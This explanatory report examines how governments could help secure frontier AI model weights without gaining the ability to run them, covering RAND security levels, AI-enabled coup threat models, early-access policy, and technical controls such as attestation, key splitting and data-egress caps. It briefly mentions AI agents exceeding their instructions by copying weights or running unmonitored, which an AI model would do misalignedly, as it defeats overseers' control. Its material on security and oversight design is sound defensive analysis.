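# Firewalls between government help with AI security and government use of the models

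## Why protecting AI models brings government agencies close to them

A firewall between AI security and AI use is a set of technical, legal and institutional limits that let government agencies help protect an AI model but bar them from using that role to run or direct it. Private companies build the most capable models, usually called frontier models, and foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to steal them. Governments know more than any company about how those services work and can act against them in ways no company can. But an agency close enough to a model to protect it may also be able to use it, which the firewall is meant to prevent.

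### What a thief gains

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the weights represent what the model knows. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the company that made it.

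Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the large cost of training it and can run it cheaply. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the US research organization RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure of the network before training, but companies find that harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might infer it from the weights anyway. These prices are two years old, and the stakes have grown since. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the research and development behind a set of weights in the billions of dollars.

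Someone who steals a copy of a model doesn't get all the know-how for building the next one, which is in code, documents and people's heads. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consider this know-how much harder to contain than weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers. They add that weights can reveal some of the know-how.

The thief also escapes supervision. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, refuse requests and ban accounts. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News that users who run a model on their own hardware can bypass its safeguards. He was talking about models whose makers publish the weights, but the same is true of any copy, whether a foreign spy or a government agency has it.

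### The five security levels

RAND's report also introduced the scale that most people in this field now use. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from national security agencies, AI companies and the security industry, lists 38 ways of stealing weights, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of what the level adds |
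|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying difficult, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights during use, four independent layers |
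| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL5 would change how a company works. Except when a model is serving users, the company would keep the model's weights on a network with no outside connection, under transfer rules so strict that even staff with approved access couldn't carry much data out of the room. It would make its own hardware and software or get them from an extremely reliable source. It would also match the protection that the US government requires for Top Secret compartmented information and protect the personal safety of its executives.

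RAND concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that the full set of measures would likely require help from the national security community. Some of the measures it listed did not exist yet. RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

Gekker and colleagues explain more fully why companies can't close the gap alone. Companies lack the legal authority to designate a classified site or run counterintelligence against a foreign service, and their testers struggle to reproduce some of the attacks that a state would try. They also have less incentive to add each further layer of security, because it costs more than the last and much of the benefit goes to the public. Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4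 in two or three with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active state support. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and they disclose that the firm could profit from their recommendations. That is a reason to treat the timelines as rough, but it doesn't weaken the point about legal authority.

RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply about whether security measures can stop the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, in which case companies hardly need the government's help. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, which would mean the government can't do much for them. The case for government help depends on both groups being wrong, which seems likely but which nobody has shown.

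### Protection in 2025 and 2026

The top level, SL5, is still largely unimplemented. A first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program covering hardware, software, personnel and facilities, so that the United States could reach SL5 if needed. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their frontier models, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), but most risk management in the industry remains voluntary.

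Everyday practice may lag well behind those documents. Five people familiar with the matter described internal complaints from before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Some employees had argued that controls were lax enough for foreign governments to obtain sensitive technical information fairly easily. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security against insiders, criminals and states. One source told the paper that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure. On October 13 the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. If the charge is true, this is a serious insider case, though it involves conversations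 rather than model weights.

As of October 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole the weights of a frontier model. There are several near relatives of such a theft:

- RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. It does not attribute either to a foreign state.
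- A jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Gekker and colleagues describe the material as including hardware designs and training software.
- In September 2026 three US agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means collecting a model's outputs and training another model on them, so the weights never leave the building. Earlier in the year Anthropic had disclosed more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security.

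Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* gives his opinion but no evidence of a theft. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The evidence does support the claim that the companies are exposed and that people are trying to steal from them.

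### What agencies can offer

The proposals for state help overlap a good deal. The main lists come from Gekker and colleagues and from an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. Agencies already provide some of this help to other industries, but much of it is still only proposed for the AI industry.

- Intelligence agencies can warn developers about who is targeting them and how, in classified or unclassified briefings.
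- Agencies can publish guidance and help write security standards, and one of them can act as the industry's main contact in government.
- Investigators can vet staff far more deeply than a commercial background check does, looking at finances, foreign contacts and travel.
- Government hackers can attack a developer's systems as a test, with methods that private testers don't have.
- The state can provide guarded sites, such as those of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, along with counterintelligence support.
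- Agencies can help a developer respond to an intrusion, and the government can pay for measures that mainly benefit the public.

Some of these kinds of help bring an agency much closer to the weights than others. In a briefing, the agency gives the company information and need not see the model at all. A successful test attack may leave government staff able to reach the weights, since the purpose of the test is to find a way to them. If a data center is on a government site, the government controls physical access to the machines, and vetting gives officials influence over who works there.

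Agencies that help protect a model also tend to be curious about the model itself. The first recommendation in The Cipher Brief is that the government learn what developers' internal models can do, including models the developers never intend to release. That is reasonable, since it's hard to decide how well to guard a model without knowing what it can do. But an official who wanted to use the model for some other purpose would also want to know this first.

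RAND's scale gives limited reassurance here because its analysis of state attackers mostly assumes a foreign nation stealing weights by stealth. RAND acknowledges that weights will be significantly harder to secure than its analysis implies where intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. A developer could in principle be very well protected against foreign spies and still have given a domestic agency authorized access.

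### How a guard could become a user

The simplest danger is that a security role could let an agency use a model secretly. An agency that had a copy of the model's weights could run the model on its own machines, where the developer would see neither the requests nor the answers. An agency inside the developer's security perimeter might get to use a new model months before the public or most of Congress knew it existed. In either position, the agency might run the model without the developer's safeguards, so that the model would carry out requests it refuses from everyone else. Nobody appears to have publicly documented an agency doing any of this through a security role.

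This access matters because very capable AI could help a small group of officials take or keep power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes exclusive access as one of three routes by which AI could help a few people seize a state. Officials or company executives demand sole access to the newest systems "on security or productivity grounds", which gives them help with weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking that nobody else can match. *AI-Enabled Coups* estimates that if AI came to match the human brain in computing efficiency by 2030, a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies. With that workforce, a group might develop autonomous weapons without human engineers who could blow the whistle, or hack into the military's existing autonomous systems. A sitting leader could also entrench their power less dramatically, by using the same systems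 to plan political strategy, produce propaganda and look for weak points in constitutional safeguards while opponents, courts and legislators had only less capable systems.

The argument applies only to AI that surpasses the best human experts in these fields, which Davidson and colleagues placed well beyond the systems of April 2025. They make no claim about how many officials would want to seize power. Company executives could use such AI to seize power as easily as officials could, so keeping agencies away from a model does not prevent a chief executive from misusing it. Davidson and colleagues want more government oversight of AI projects, along with information security strong enough to stop anyone, including senior executives, from making unauthorized use of models without guardrails. Good security is therefore part of the remedy, provided that it also restricts the people who supply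 it.

A government could instead give up on separation and put AI development under state control. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines a government-run project without endorsing it, and lists theft of model weights and internal power grabs among the crises it should plan for. In such a project, the same government would protect the models and use them. Davidson and colleagues would avoid centralization unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A firewall is for the case where developers stay private and still need the government's help with security.

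### The firewall and its two tests

Here, using a model means running it, retraining it, choosing its tasks, or deciding who else may run it. A firewall keeps agencies from doing any of these through their security work. It doesn't stop the government from buying access to a model under an ordinary contract, and it doesn't determine which government uses are legitimate.

Any proposed firewall has to let the help work while preventing agencies from using the model. If a developer gave agencies no access, they would have little chance to misuse the model, but also little chance to find a vulnerability that a foreign service is about to exploit. If it gave a trusted agency full access in return for a promise not to use the model, the help might be excellent, but the exclusion would last only as long as the agency kept its promise. Meeting both requirements is hardest for kinds of help that seem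 to need deep access, such as test attacks and the response to a live intrusion. Gekker and colleagues address a related problem when they ask for clear decision rights and independent audits so that neither government nor industry dominates a partnership, but an agency could use a model in secret without dominating the partnership.

Building a firewall starts with deciding which help to allow and which uses to forbid, and with giving security staff access that does not let them run the model. It then needs a written rule on what the help may be used for, and the presidential directives of 2026 are a natural place to look for one. It also needs a decision on which agency helps and who holds the weights or their keys, and limits on the leverage that secrecy gives. Finally, it needs outsiders who can check compliance and a plan for emergencies, when officials will most want to lift the limits.

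## Deciding which help to allow and which uses to forbid

The first choice in building a firewall is its scope, meaning which acts it bars and which kinds of help it allows. A rule that only told agencies not to "use" a model they help protect would leave much unclear. A tester who sends the model one question, an official who copies its weights to a government server, and an adviser who persuades the company to delay a release might each deny having used it.

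### Seven acts that a rule could bar

- Querying the model means sending it requests and reading the answers. If the company runs the model on its own machines, it can keep a record of both.
- Copying the model means taking its weights. A copy lets the holder do most of the other things on this list out of the company's sight.
- Retraining the model means changing its weights with further training, so that it behaves differently or gets better at some task.
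- Removing its safeguards means switching off the filters and refusals that stop it from carrying out dangerous requests.
- Choosing its tasks means deciding what the model works on, even if company staff do the typing.
- Getting it before others means running a model that the public, rival agencies and Congress can't yet run.
- Blocking others means deciding who else may run the model, or when.

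Some of these acts are hard to separate. According to Davidson and colleagues, any fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialized set of examples) could produce a model that breaks the rules its makers gave it, and technical staff fine-tune models frequently. A rule that banned removing safeguards but allowed retraining would therefore be easy to get around. Davidson and colleagues suggest taking a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training, storing it in several safe places and checking regularly that it still matches. These checks would reveal tampering with the company's own model, but not with a copy that someone had already taken.

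Copying needs the strictest rule for this reason, and federal agencies have also singled it out in guidance on AI agents that exceed their instructions. In October 2026 the standards agency NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence, published ten voluntary practices for handling such agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies were particularly worried about two routes to lasting access, copying model weights and running a model without monitoring.

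An agency can help choose a model's tasks without operating the model. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Treasury to consult the NSA and other agencies and set up a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and rank the repairs. If companies search with their own models, whoever sets the priorities partly decides what those models work on. The stated purpose is defensive, but an intelligence agency with a say in the priorities could steer the search toward software it wanted to break into.

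### Early access and the power to delay

The same order makes voluntary early access official policy. The NSA director decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

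A company's consent to government testing may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. In *Locked Down*, an essay on the growing role of US security agencies in AI, Leicht argues that early access matters mainly because it gives officials the option to intervene. If the NSA sees a model first, he 
argues, it can delay the release by prolonging its evaluation, without a formal ban. In Leicht's account, the government had already stopped Anthropic from widening access under its Project Glasswing, told OpenAI to delay releasing its 5.6 models, and used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. A contributor to Tech Policy Press called the testing framework under the order "voluntary in name only", because companies that refuse face the threat of export controls. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use the review period to extract concessions,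 and warned that classified thresholds could let it widen the review without public notice.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how freely a developer can refuse. The White House finalized the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Whatever the framework's terms, a firewall that kept agencies from running a model but let them delay its release would leave them with a good deal of power over the model.

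### How much access the help needs

Any version of the rule would allow many kinds of security help. The October practices, for example, would be allowed because a company only has to read them. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. A notification tells officials about an incident but doesn't let them run the model.

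Limiting the government to help of this kind would be easy to police, but it would give up much of the protection. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compared four approaches for AI developers. They rated voluntary cooperation lowest for security, even when it includes intelligence sharing, staff vetting and government test attacks. They gave the highest rating to standards that Congress makes mandatory and officials enforce with audits, on-site inspections and their own test attacks. They think this approach has the best chance of stopping hostile states, but it also sends the most officials into the companies and costs industry a lot. The ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they suggest that a firewall which keeps officials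 out altogether would sacrifice too much security to be worthwhile.

### Three hard cases

Most test attacks don't need a running model. To test whether the weights can be stolen, the developer can put a worthless file of the same size where the weights would be and see whether the testers can get it out. But some attacks go through a running model, such as tricking an AI agent inside the company's network. Davidson and colleagues also want a designated team to try to reach models without safeguards in as realistic a setting as possible, which a worthless file can't provide. In these cases the company could run the model itself, record everything the testers send, and end their access when the test is over. Whether any test needs the unencrypted weights is a separate, technical question.

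Capability evaluations are harder. An evaluation measures what a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network. Evaluators have to query the model, want to do so before release, and may need its safeguards turned off, because safeguards can hide what it can do. A legitimate evaluation can therefore involve three of the seven acts. An intelligence agency can also use the results to judge how useful the model would be in its own operations. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary testing program and that its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models.

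Davidson and colleagues offer several ways to narrow such access, mainly with company insiders in mind. A developer could make a version without safeguards only when a particular evaluation needs it, and perhaps delete it afterwards. It could also allow access only through an interface that logs every request, or require several people to approve each session. Leicht would move much of the work to private evaluators, who he thinks already have more expertise than anyone else outside the developers. An agency could then receive the results without running the model. But the government can't easily share its secret attack methods with a private firm, so for tests that use them, agency staff would have to query the model under the same recording rules as a test attacker.

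The third case is using the model to find flaws in the developer's own defenses. This may become one of the best ways to protect a model, and Davidson and colleagues want people who secure critical systems, especially at AI developers and in the military, to get powerful cyber capabilities before others do. But finding a flaw is the first step in exploiting it as well as in fixing it. They propose either that several people oversee the work, so that no one is alone in knowing about an important flaw, or that an AI system monitor the people involved until someone has verified the repair. A firewall could also require that the developer's staff run the model and that the agency only suggest where to look.

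Even then, what the model finds may be as valuable to an agency as the model itself. In December 2026, the NSA said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems now in use, according to the Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). The NSA urged everyone to upgrade, as a defender should. An agency that learned of such discoveries through a security role and kept quiet could read other people's messages without querying the model. So the scope has to cover findings too, with a duty to report flaws to whoever can fix them.

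### What agencies can simply buy

The biggest gap in any such firewall is that an agency can get a model by paying for it. Executive Order 14409 encourages this by directing officials to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Some agencies already have frontier models. Parts of the NSA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 until June 2026, when they lost it after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and for targeting in the fighting with Iran.

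A firewall can stop a security role from giving an agency access that is secret, exclusive or unlogged, but it can't end government use of AI. Access is secret if the people who should supervise the agency don't know about it, exclusive if nobody else can run a comparable model at the time, and unlogged if it leaves no record that an outsider could later review. An ordinary purchase is usually less secret and less exclusive, because the company knows it has a customer and sells the same model to others. The company can also refuse a sale or write limits into the contract.

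Purchases don't always leave a better record, however. Forethought notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, so the company keeps no copy of the requests or answers. An agency that is held to a strict firewall while it helps secure the models might therefore face looser rules when it buys access to them. It could even sign a classified contract for an unreleased model without safeguards, which would give it nearly everything the firewall was meant to deny it. Only rules on government purchasing can prevent this. The firewall is still worth having, because it requires the agency to get the company's agreement to a sale before using the models, even if its security work has already given it a way in.

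### What others have proposed

None of the main proposals is a firewall in this sense, though each includes elements that a firewall could use. The candidate rules of Davidson and colleagues come from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. They would have AI systems follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around a developer's security. Developers would log and review their own staff's use of AI. Many people in companies, government and the legislature would get access to the models best at strategy, and government systems would not serve partisan interests. These rules would restrict what a model does, whoever is asking, so an agency could follow all of them even if it had gained its access by guarding the model. Davidson and colleagues say they are quite uncertain which specific rules would work best.

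Forethought's later policy ideas for government use of AI include comprehensive logging, with the logs treated as federal records, and automatic alerts to an oversight body when an AI system behaves suspiciously. They would also give the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, more capacity to examine AI in national security. Logging is probably the most useful part for a firewall, since a complete log would cover access through a security role as well as purchased access. Forethought also wants a template for state-led AI projects prepared now, because officials in a crisis tend to use existing plans. The template would include a board with several parties on it, outside audits, powers that expire on a set date, and guarantees that no single company gains control.

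The government-run project that Hastings-Woodhouse examines would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive work. The proposal has seven safety features:

- channels for reporting dangers and dissent
- rules for pausing development
- a board with legal authority
- audit and risk monitoring
- an office for foreign threats and crisis planning
- research on verifying international agreements
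- a plan for automated research

A firewall would have nothing to separate in such a project, and Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the general problem of concentrated power outside the report's scope.

Two details still apply to a firewall. First, the board would decide whether training or running a model is technically safe and, as far as possible, stay out of decisions about its strategic use. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that there is no clear line between the two, since fear of falling behind a rival can change how much risk a board accepts. A firewall has a similar problem, because officials who judge how well to guard a model will form views about what it's for. Second, the office tracking foreign progress would be strictly separate from the teams building AGI, so that nobody exaggerates the threat to justify going faster. An agency has a similar conflict of interest if it warns a company about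 spies but would itself gain from getting inside the company's systems.

Leicht proposes dividing power between civilian and intelligence agencies, between Congress and the executive branch, and between the government and outside bodies. Leicht supports a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would give independent evaluators a role. Leicht also supports protection for whistleblowers and a body that could investigate AI incidents and demand evidence. These measures would make it harder for one agency to misuse a model unnoticed. But they concern who takes part, and Leicht does not propose barring an agency that helps with security from using the model.

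### The case against barring use

Many people would say that an elected government has a better claim to direct such powerful systems than unelected company executives. Leicht, who worries about state control, still grants that officials have "a very strong mandate" to act and arguably a duty. Defenders of a firewall can reply that the mandate belongs to a government acting through laws and budgets, and doesn't pass automatically to whichever agency helps secure the models. The firewall still lets Congress authorize a use and agencies buy access. But if Congress doesn't act, a bar on agency use leaves many decisions to company executives by default.

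A ban could also weaken the country's defenses. An agency that discovers a foreign attack while helping a developer might want to use the developer's newest model against it immediately, without waiting for a purchase. Forethought accepts that rules may slow the government's adoption of AI, and that protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition. Davidson and colleagues add that overcautious rules are easier for someone seeking power to remove, because they reduce productivity so much. These are good reasons to ban few acts and to allow others with conditions. If the developer runs its model on the attack and shares the results, the agency gets most of the benefit, though it then depends on the developer's cooperation.

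The objection about company insiders is harder to answer. Davidson and colleagues regard senior executives as the most significant threat inside an AI developer, and if agencies stay away from the model, there is one less outsider who might catch an executive misusing it. But officials can inspect the records of who used a model without using it themselves. A firewall should let them see those records and hold executives to the same approval rules as everyone else.

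Davidson and colleagues would go further and let governments veto especially dangerous projects or deployments, which conflicts with a flat ban on blocking others. The rules can resolve this by barring agencies from using their security role to block a release, and leaving any veto to a regulator whose powers come from a public law. Otherwise the agency that guards a company could make its help depend on the company's release plans.

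A scope rule based on these arguments would treat the main acts roughly as follows.

| Act by an agency in a security role | Status | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Giving briefings, writing standards, vetting staff | Permitted | The company makes its own hiring decisions |
| Attacking storage that holds a worthless file | Permitted | The agency reports every flaw to the developer |
| Reading records of who used the model | Permitted | Reading them gives no ability to run it |
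| Querying a running model in a test or evaluation | Conditional | The company runs it, records every request and sets an end date |
| Testing a version without safeguards | Conditional | The developer makes it for one test, several people approve, and the developer deletes it |
| Seeing a model before release | Conditional | Only for a stated test, never for the agency's own operations |
| Suggesting where the model should look for flaws | Conditional | Only in the developer's defenses, and the developer gets the findings |
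| Copying or retraining the model | Barred | |
| Setting it any other task | Barred | The agency can buy access under an ordinary contract |
| Delaying a release or choosing who else gets access | Barred | A regulator may do so under a public law |

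## Giving security staff access without the ability to run the model

A rule against running a model is easier to trust if the people it covers couldn't run the model anyway. Developers can arrange this for most kinds of security help by setting up the work carefully. Agency staff can then brief a developer, vet its employees, watch its networks and even attack its systems without gaining the ability to run the model. The exceptions are kinds of help that give an agency control of the building, the chips or the chips' built-in software, because nearly every technical safeguard depends on nobody having tampered with those.

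### What running a model requires

Anyone who wants to run a model needs three things:

- weights in readable form, or a working interface to a copy that someone else is running
- enough computing power, which comes with the interface if there is one
- permission from whatever controls the job, such as the login system, the software that assigns work to chips, or the server that releases decryption keys

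A large intelligence agency with readable weights could probably meet the other two conditions on its own machines. So a firewall has to keep readable weights and working interfaces away from the agency, and leave the permission with someone else.

The weights have to be readable somewhere for anyone to use the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, explains that a model produces its answers through operations such as matrix multiplication, which need the actual values of the weights. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are not yet fast enough for large models. The practical aim is to make the place where the weights are readable as small and closed as possible.

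Someone with access to a working interface can use a model without having its weights. According to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, access given to an outside contractor in April 2026 reportedly let an unauthorized group reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. If so, the group could use the model without stealing a copy of it.

### What each kind of help gives an agency

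The table shows what an agency would gain from each kind of help if the developer took no special precautions.

| Help | Weights or a working interface | Computing power | Permission to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | No | No | No |
| Staff vetting | No | No | Only through influence over the people who hold it |
| Site guarding | Storage drives, if guards can enter the machine rooms | Physical access to the machines | No |
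| Supply-chain checks | Later, if the agency alters a part | No | Later, if the altered part controls the job |
| Network monitoring | Possibly, if the traffic is readable | No | Possibly, through passwords in the traffic |
| Test attacks | Yes, if an attack on the real system succeeds | The developer's own machines | Yes, if the testers take over the right account |
| Intrusion response | Often, through administrator access | The developer's own machines | Often |
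| Hosting | Drives and memory | Yes | Often, through the site's administration tools |

Test attacks can give testers much of the access an agency would need to run the model secretly. For exercises that simulate an attack by a top state, Gekker and colleagues want testers to have insider credentials, physical access, full knowledge of the system, and the network access that an undiscovered software flaw would provide.

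Intrusion response raises a similar problem. A developer under attack might cut off the servers that run the model, cancel users' access or restore an earlier version. Anyone who can do these things has administrator powers over the running system and may be able to start a job as well as stop one.

Hosting a model gives the most access to it. Cohere's *Security Model* says that in an ordinary data center, the company that supplies the machines can read anything in their memory. Cohere, an AI developer, has an interest in saying this because it sells a service meant to prevent it, but the point is not controversial.

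### Encrypting the weights and controlling the keys

The basic protection is to encrypt the weights wherever they are stored and keep the key in tamper-resistant hardware. A guard who stole the drives would then be unable to read the weights or run the model. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes a small-scale version for devices outside data centers. An attacker can easily get the encrypted model from these devices, but the software derives the decryption key from another key that only the secure part of the chip can read. The design also uses encryption that detects changes to the file. Without it, an attacker might flip individual bits, watch how the model's answers changed, and gradually work out the weights.

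Encrypting stored weights doesn't protect them once the model is running. Confidential computing protects them at that stage by decrypting them only inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the hardware. The machine's operating system can't read the memory there, and the usual tools for watching or pausing a program don't work there. Large models run mainly on AI chips rather than on a computer's main processor, so the sealed area has to include those chips. In the simpler design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the weights stay encrypted until they are inside the AI chip. In another, the main processor decrypts them in its own sealed area and encrypts them again for the AI chip, which leaves two places to defend.

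The hardware also has to establish which program is about to receive the weights, which is the job of attestation. The release of a key works roughly like this:

1. As the machine starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprints with a private key that outsiders can't read.
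3. A key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.
4. If everything matches, the server releases the key to the weights in a form that only the sealed area can open.
5. The approved program decrypts the weights there and runs the model.

If an agency started its own program on the same machine, the fingerprints would be different and the agency would not get the key. The same technique can identify the model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which the hardware fingerprints the weights once at startup and signs a statement of which model ran. An outside checker could use these statements to find out whether someone had substituted a version without safeguards.

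Whoever controls the list of approved software can approve a program that writes the weights to a file, and the hardware will then run that program as designed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that even when a cloud company's staff can't log in to a machine, they may still have administration tools that can copy it or change its security settings. An agency in a security role therefore shouldn't be able to change the list or those settings on its own. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest sealing the weights from the start of training so that even the developer can't read them directly, which would restrict executives as well as agencies.

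### Splitting a key among several people

Threshold control prevents anyone from unlocking the weights alone. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a key into n shares so that any k of them can restore it, while fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. One person gets the line's height at x = 1, which is 10. The others get its heights at x = 2 and x = 3, which are 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line, so two people together can follow it back to x = 0 and find the 7. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key, some line passes through that person's point.

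For a larger k, the developer uses a curve with more random terms, where s is the key:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

The shares are f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n). Any k of them determine the curve and therefore s, while k − 1 of them fit every possible s equally well. Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime, so totals wrap around like hours on a clock. Otherwise the size of a share could reveal something about the size of the key.

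This mathematical guarantee covers only the shares. If the holders reassemble the key on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can keep a copy of the key, so they should reassemble it inside sealed hardware. They should also know what they are approving. If two people unlock the weights for a repair and the machine stays unlocked for a month, their approval covers everything anyone runs on it that month. An agency that holds k shares, or can pressure k holders, has the key, so choosing the holders is as much an institutional question as a technical one.

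The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for two people to approve sensitive operations on the most capable models, and recommends enforcing this with split keys or software that waits for several approvals. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must come from the most thoroughly vetted group of employees.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

A model's weights are much larger than most of the data that needs to leave the machines running it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore puts the weights in an isolated network inside a single building and limits outgoing data with hardware, so the limit holds even if hackers take over the software undetected.

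An illustrative example shows how much time this buys. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If only 10 gigabytes a day can leave the network, copying the whole model takes about 100 days:

copying time = size of the weights ÷ daily limit = 1,000 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 100 days

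Storing each parameter in half a byte, which reduces accuracy somewhat, would cut this to 50 days. Running the model in ten places with separate limits could cut the original figure to 10 days, because a thief could take a different tenth from each. A developer would therefore need to apply a single limit to all copies combined. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* doesn't yet set a number for this limit, since the right one depends on the model's size and on which attackers the developer is defending against.

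The cap doesn't slow down a person who can remove drives. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, and the whole theft might take an afternoon. The weights therefore need both encryption, which makes stolen drives useless, and the cap, which slows anyone who gets at the readable weights over the network. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, transfers above the limit leave on encrypted physical media, so someone has to control the people who carry those drives.

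The cap also doesn't prevent an agency from using the model. Ten gigabytes of plain text holds over a billion words, far more than an agency's staff could read in a day, so an agency with a working interface could use the model all day without reaching a limit that makes copying it very slow. Know-how also gets past a cap easily. RAND notes in its work on algorithmic insights that such insights can leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen.

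Logs can help with the use that a cap allows. In a common design for tamper-evident logs, each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who controlled the whole machine could rebuild the chain from the altered entry onward, so the developer should regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a way to cover many records with one hardware signature, so detailed records needn't be very slow to make. But even a perfect log records misuse only after it has begun, and it's of little use unless someone independent reads it.

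### Secure weight modules

Confidential computing adds protection to general-purpose chips. Gekker and colleagues point out that even the most advanced versions depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. They propose a dedicated device, called a secure weight module, that would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant case.

The device would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. The owner would write the weights once into a separate area of memory, and fixed pathways would let the chip use them for calculations without sending them anywhere else. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything outside a short list of valid operations. If the case detected an attempt to open it, the device would erase its secrets. Because the design is relatively simple, engineers might be able to prove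 mathematically that it has the most important security properties, which is probably impractical for an ordinary AI chip.

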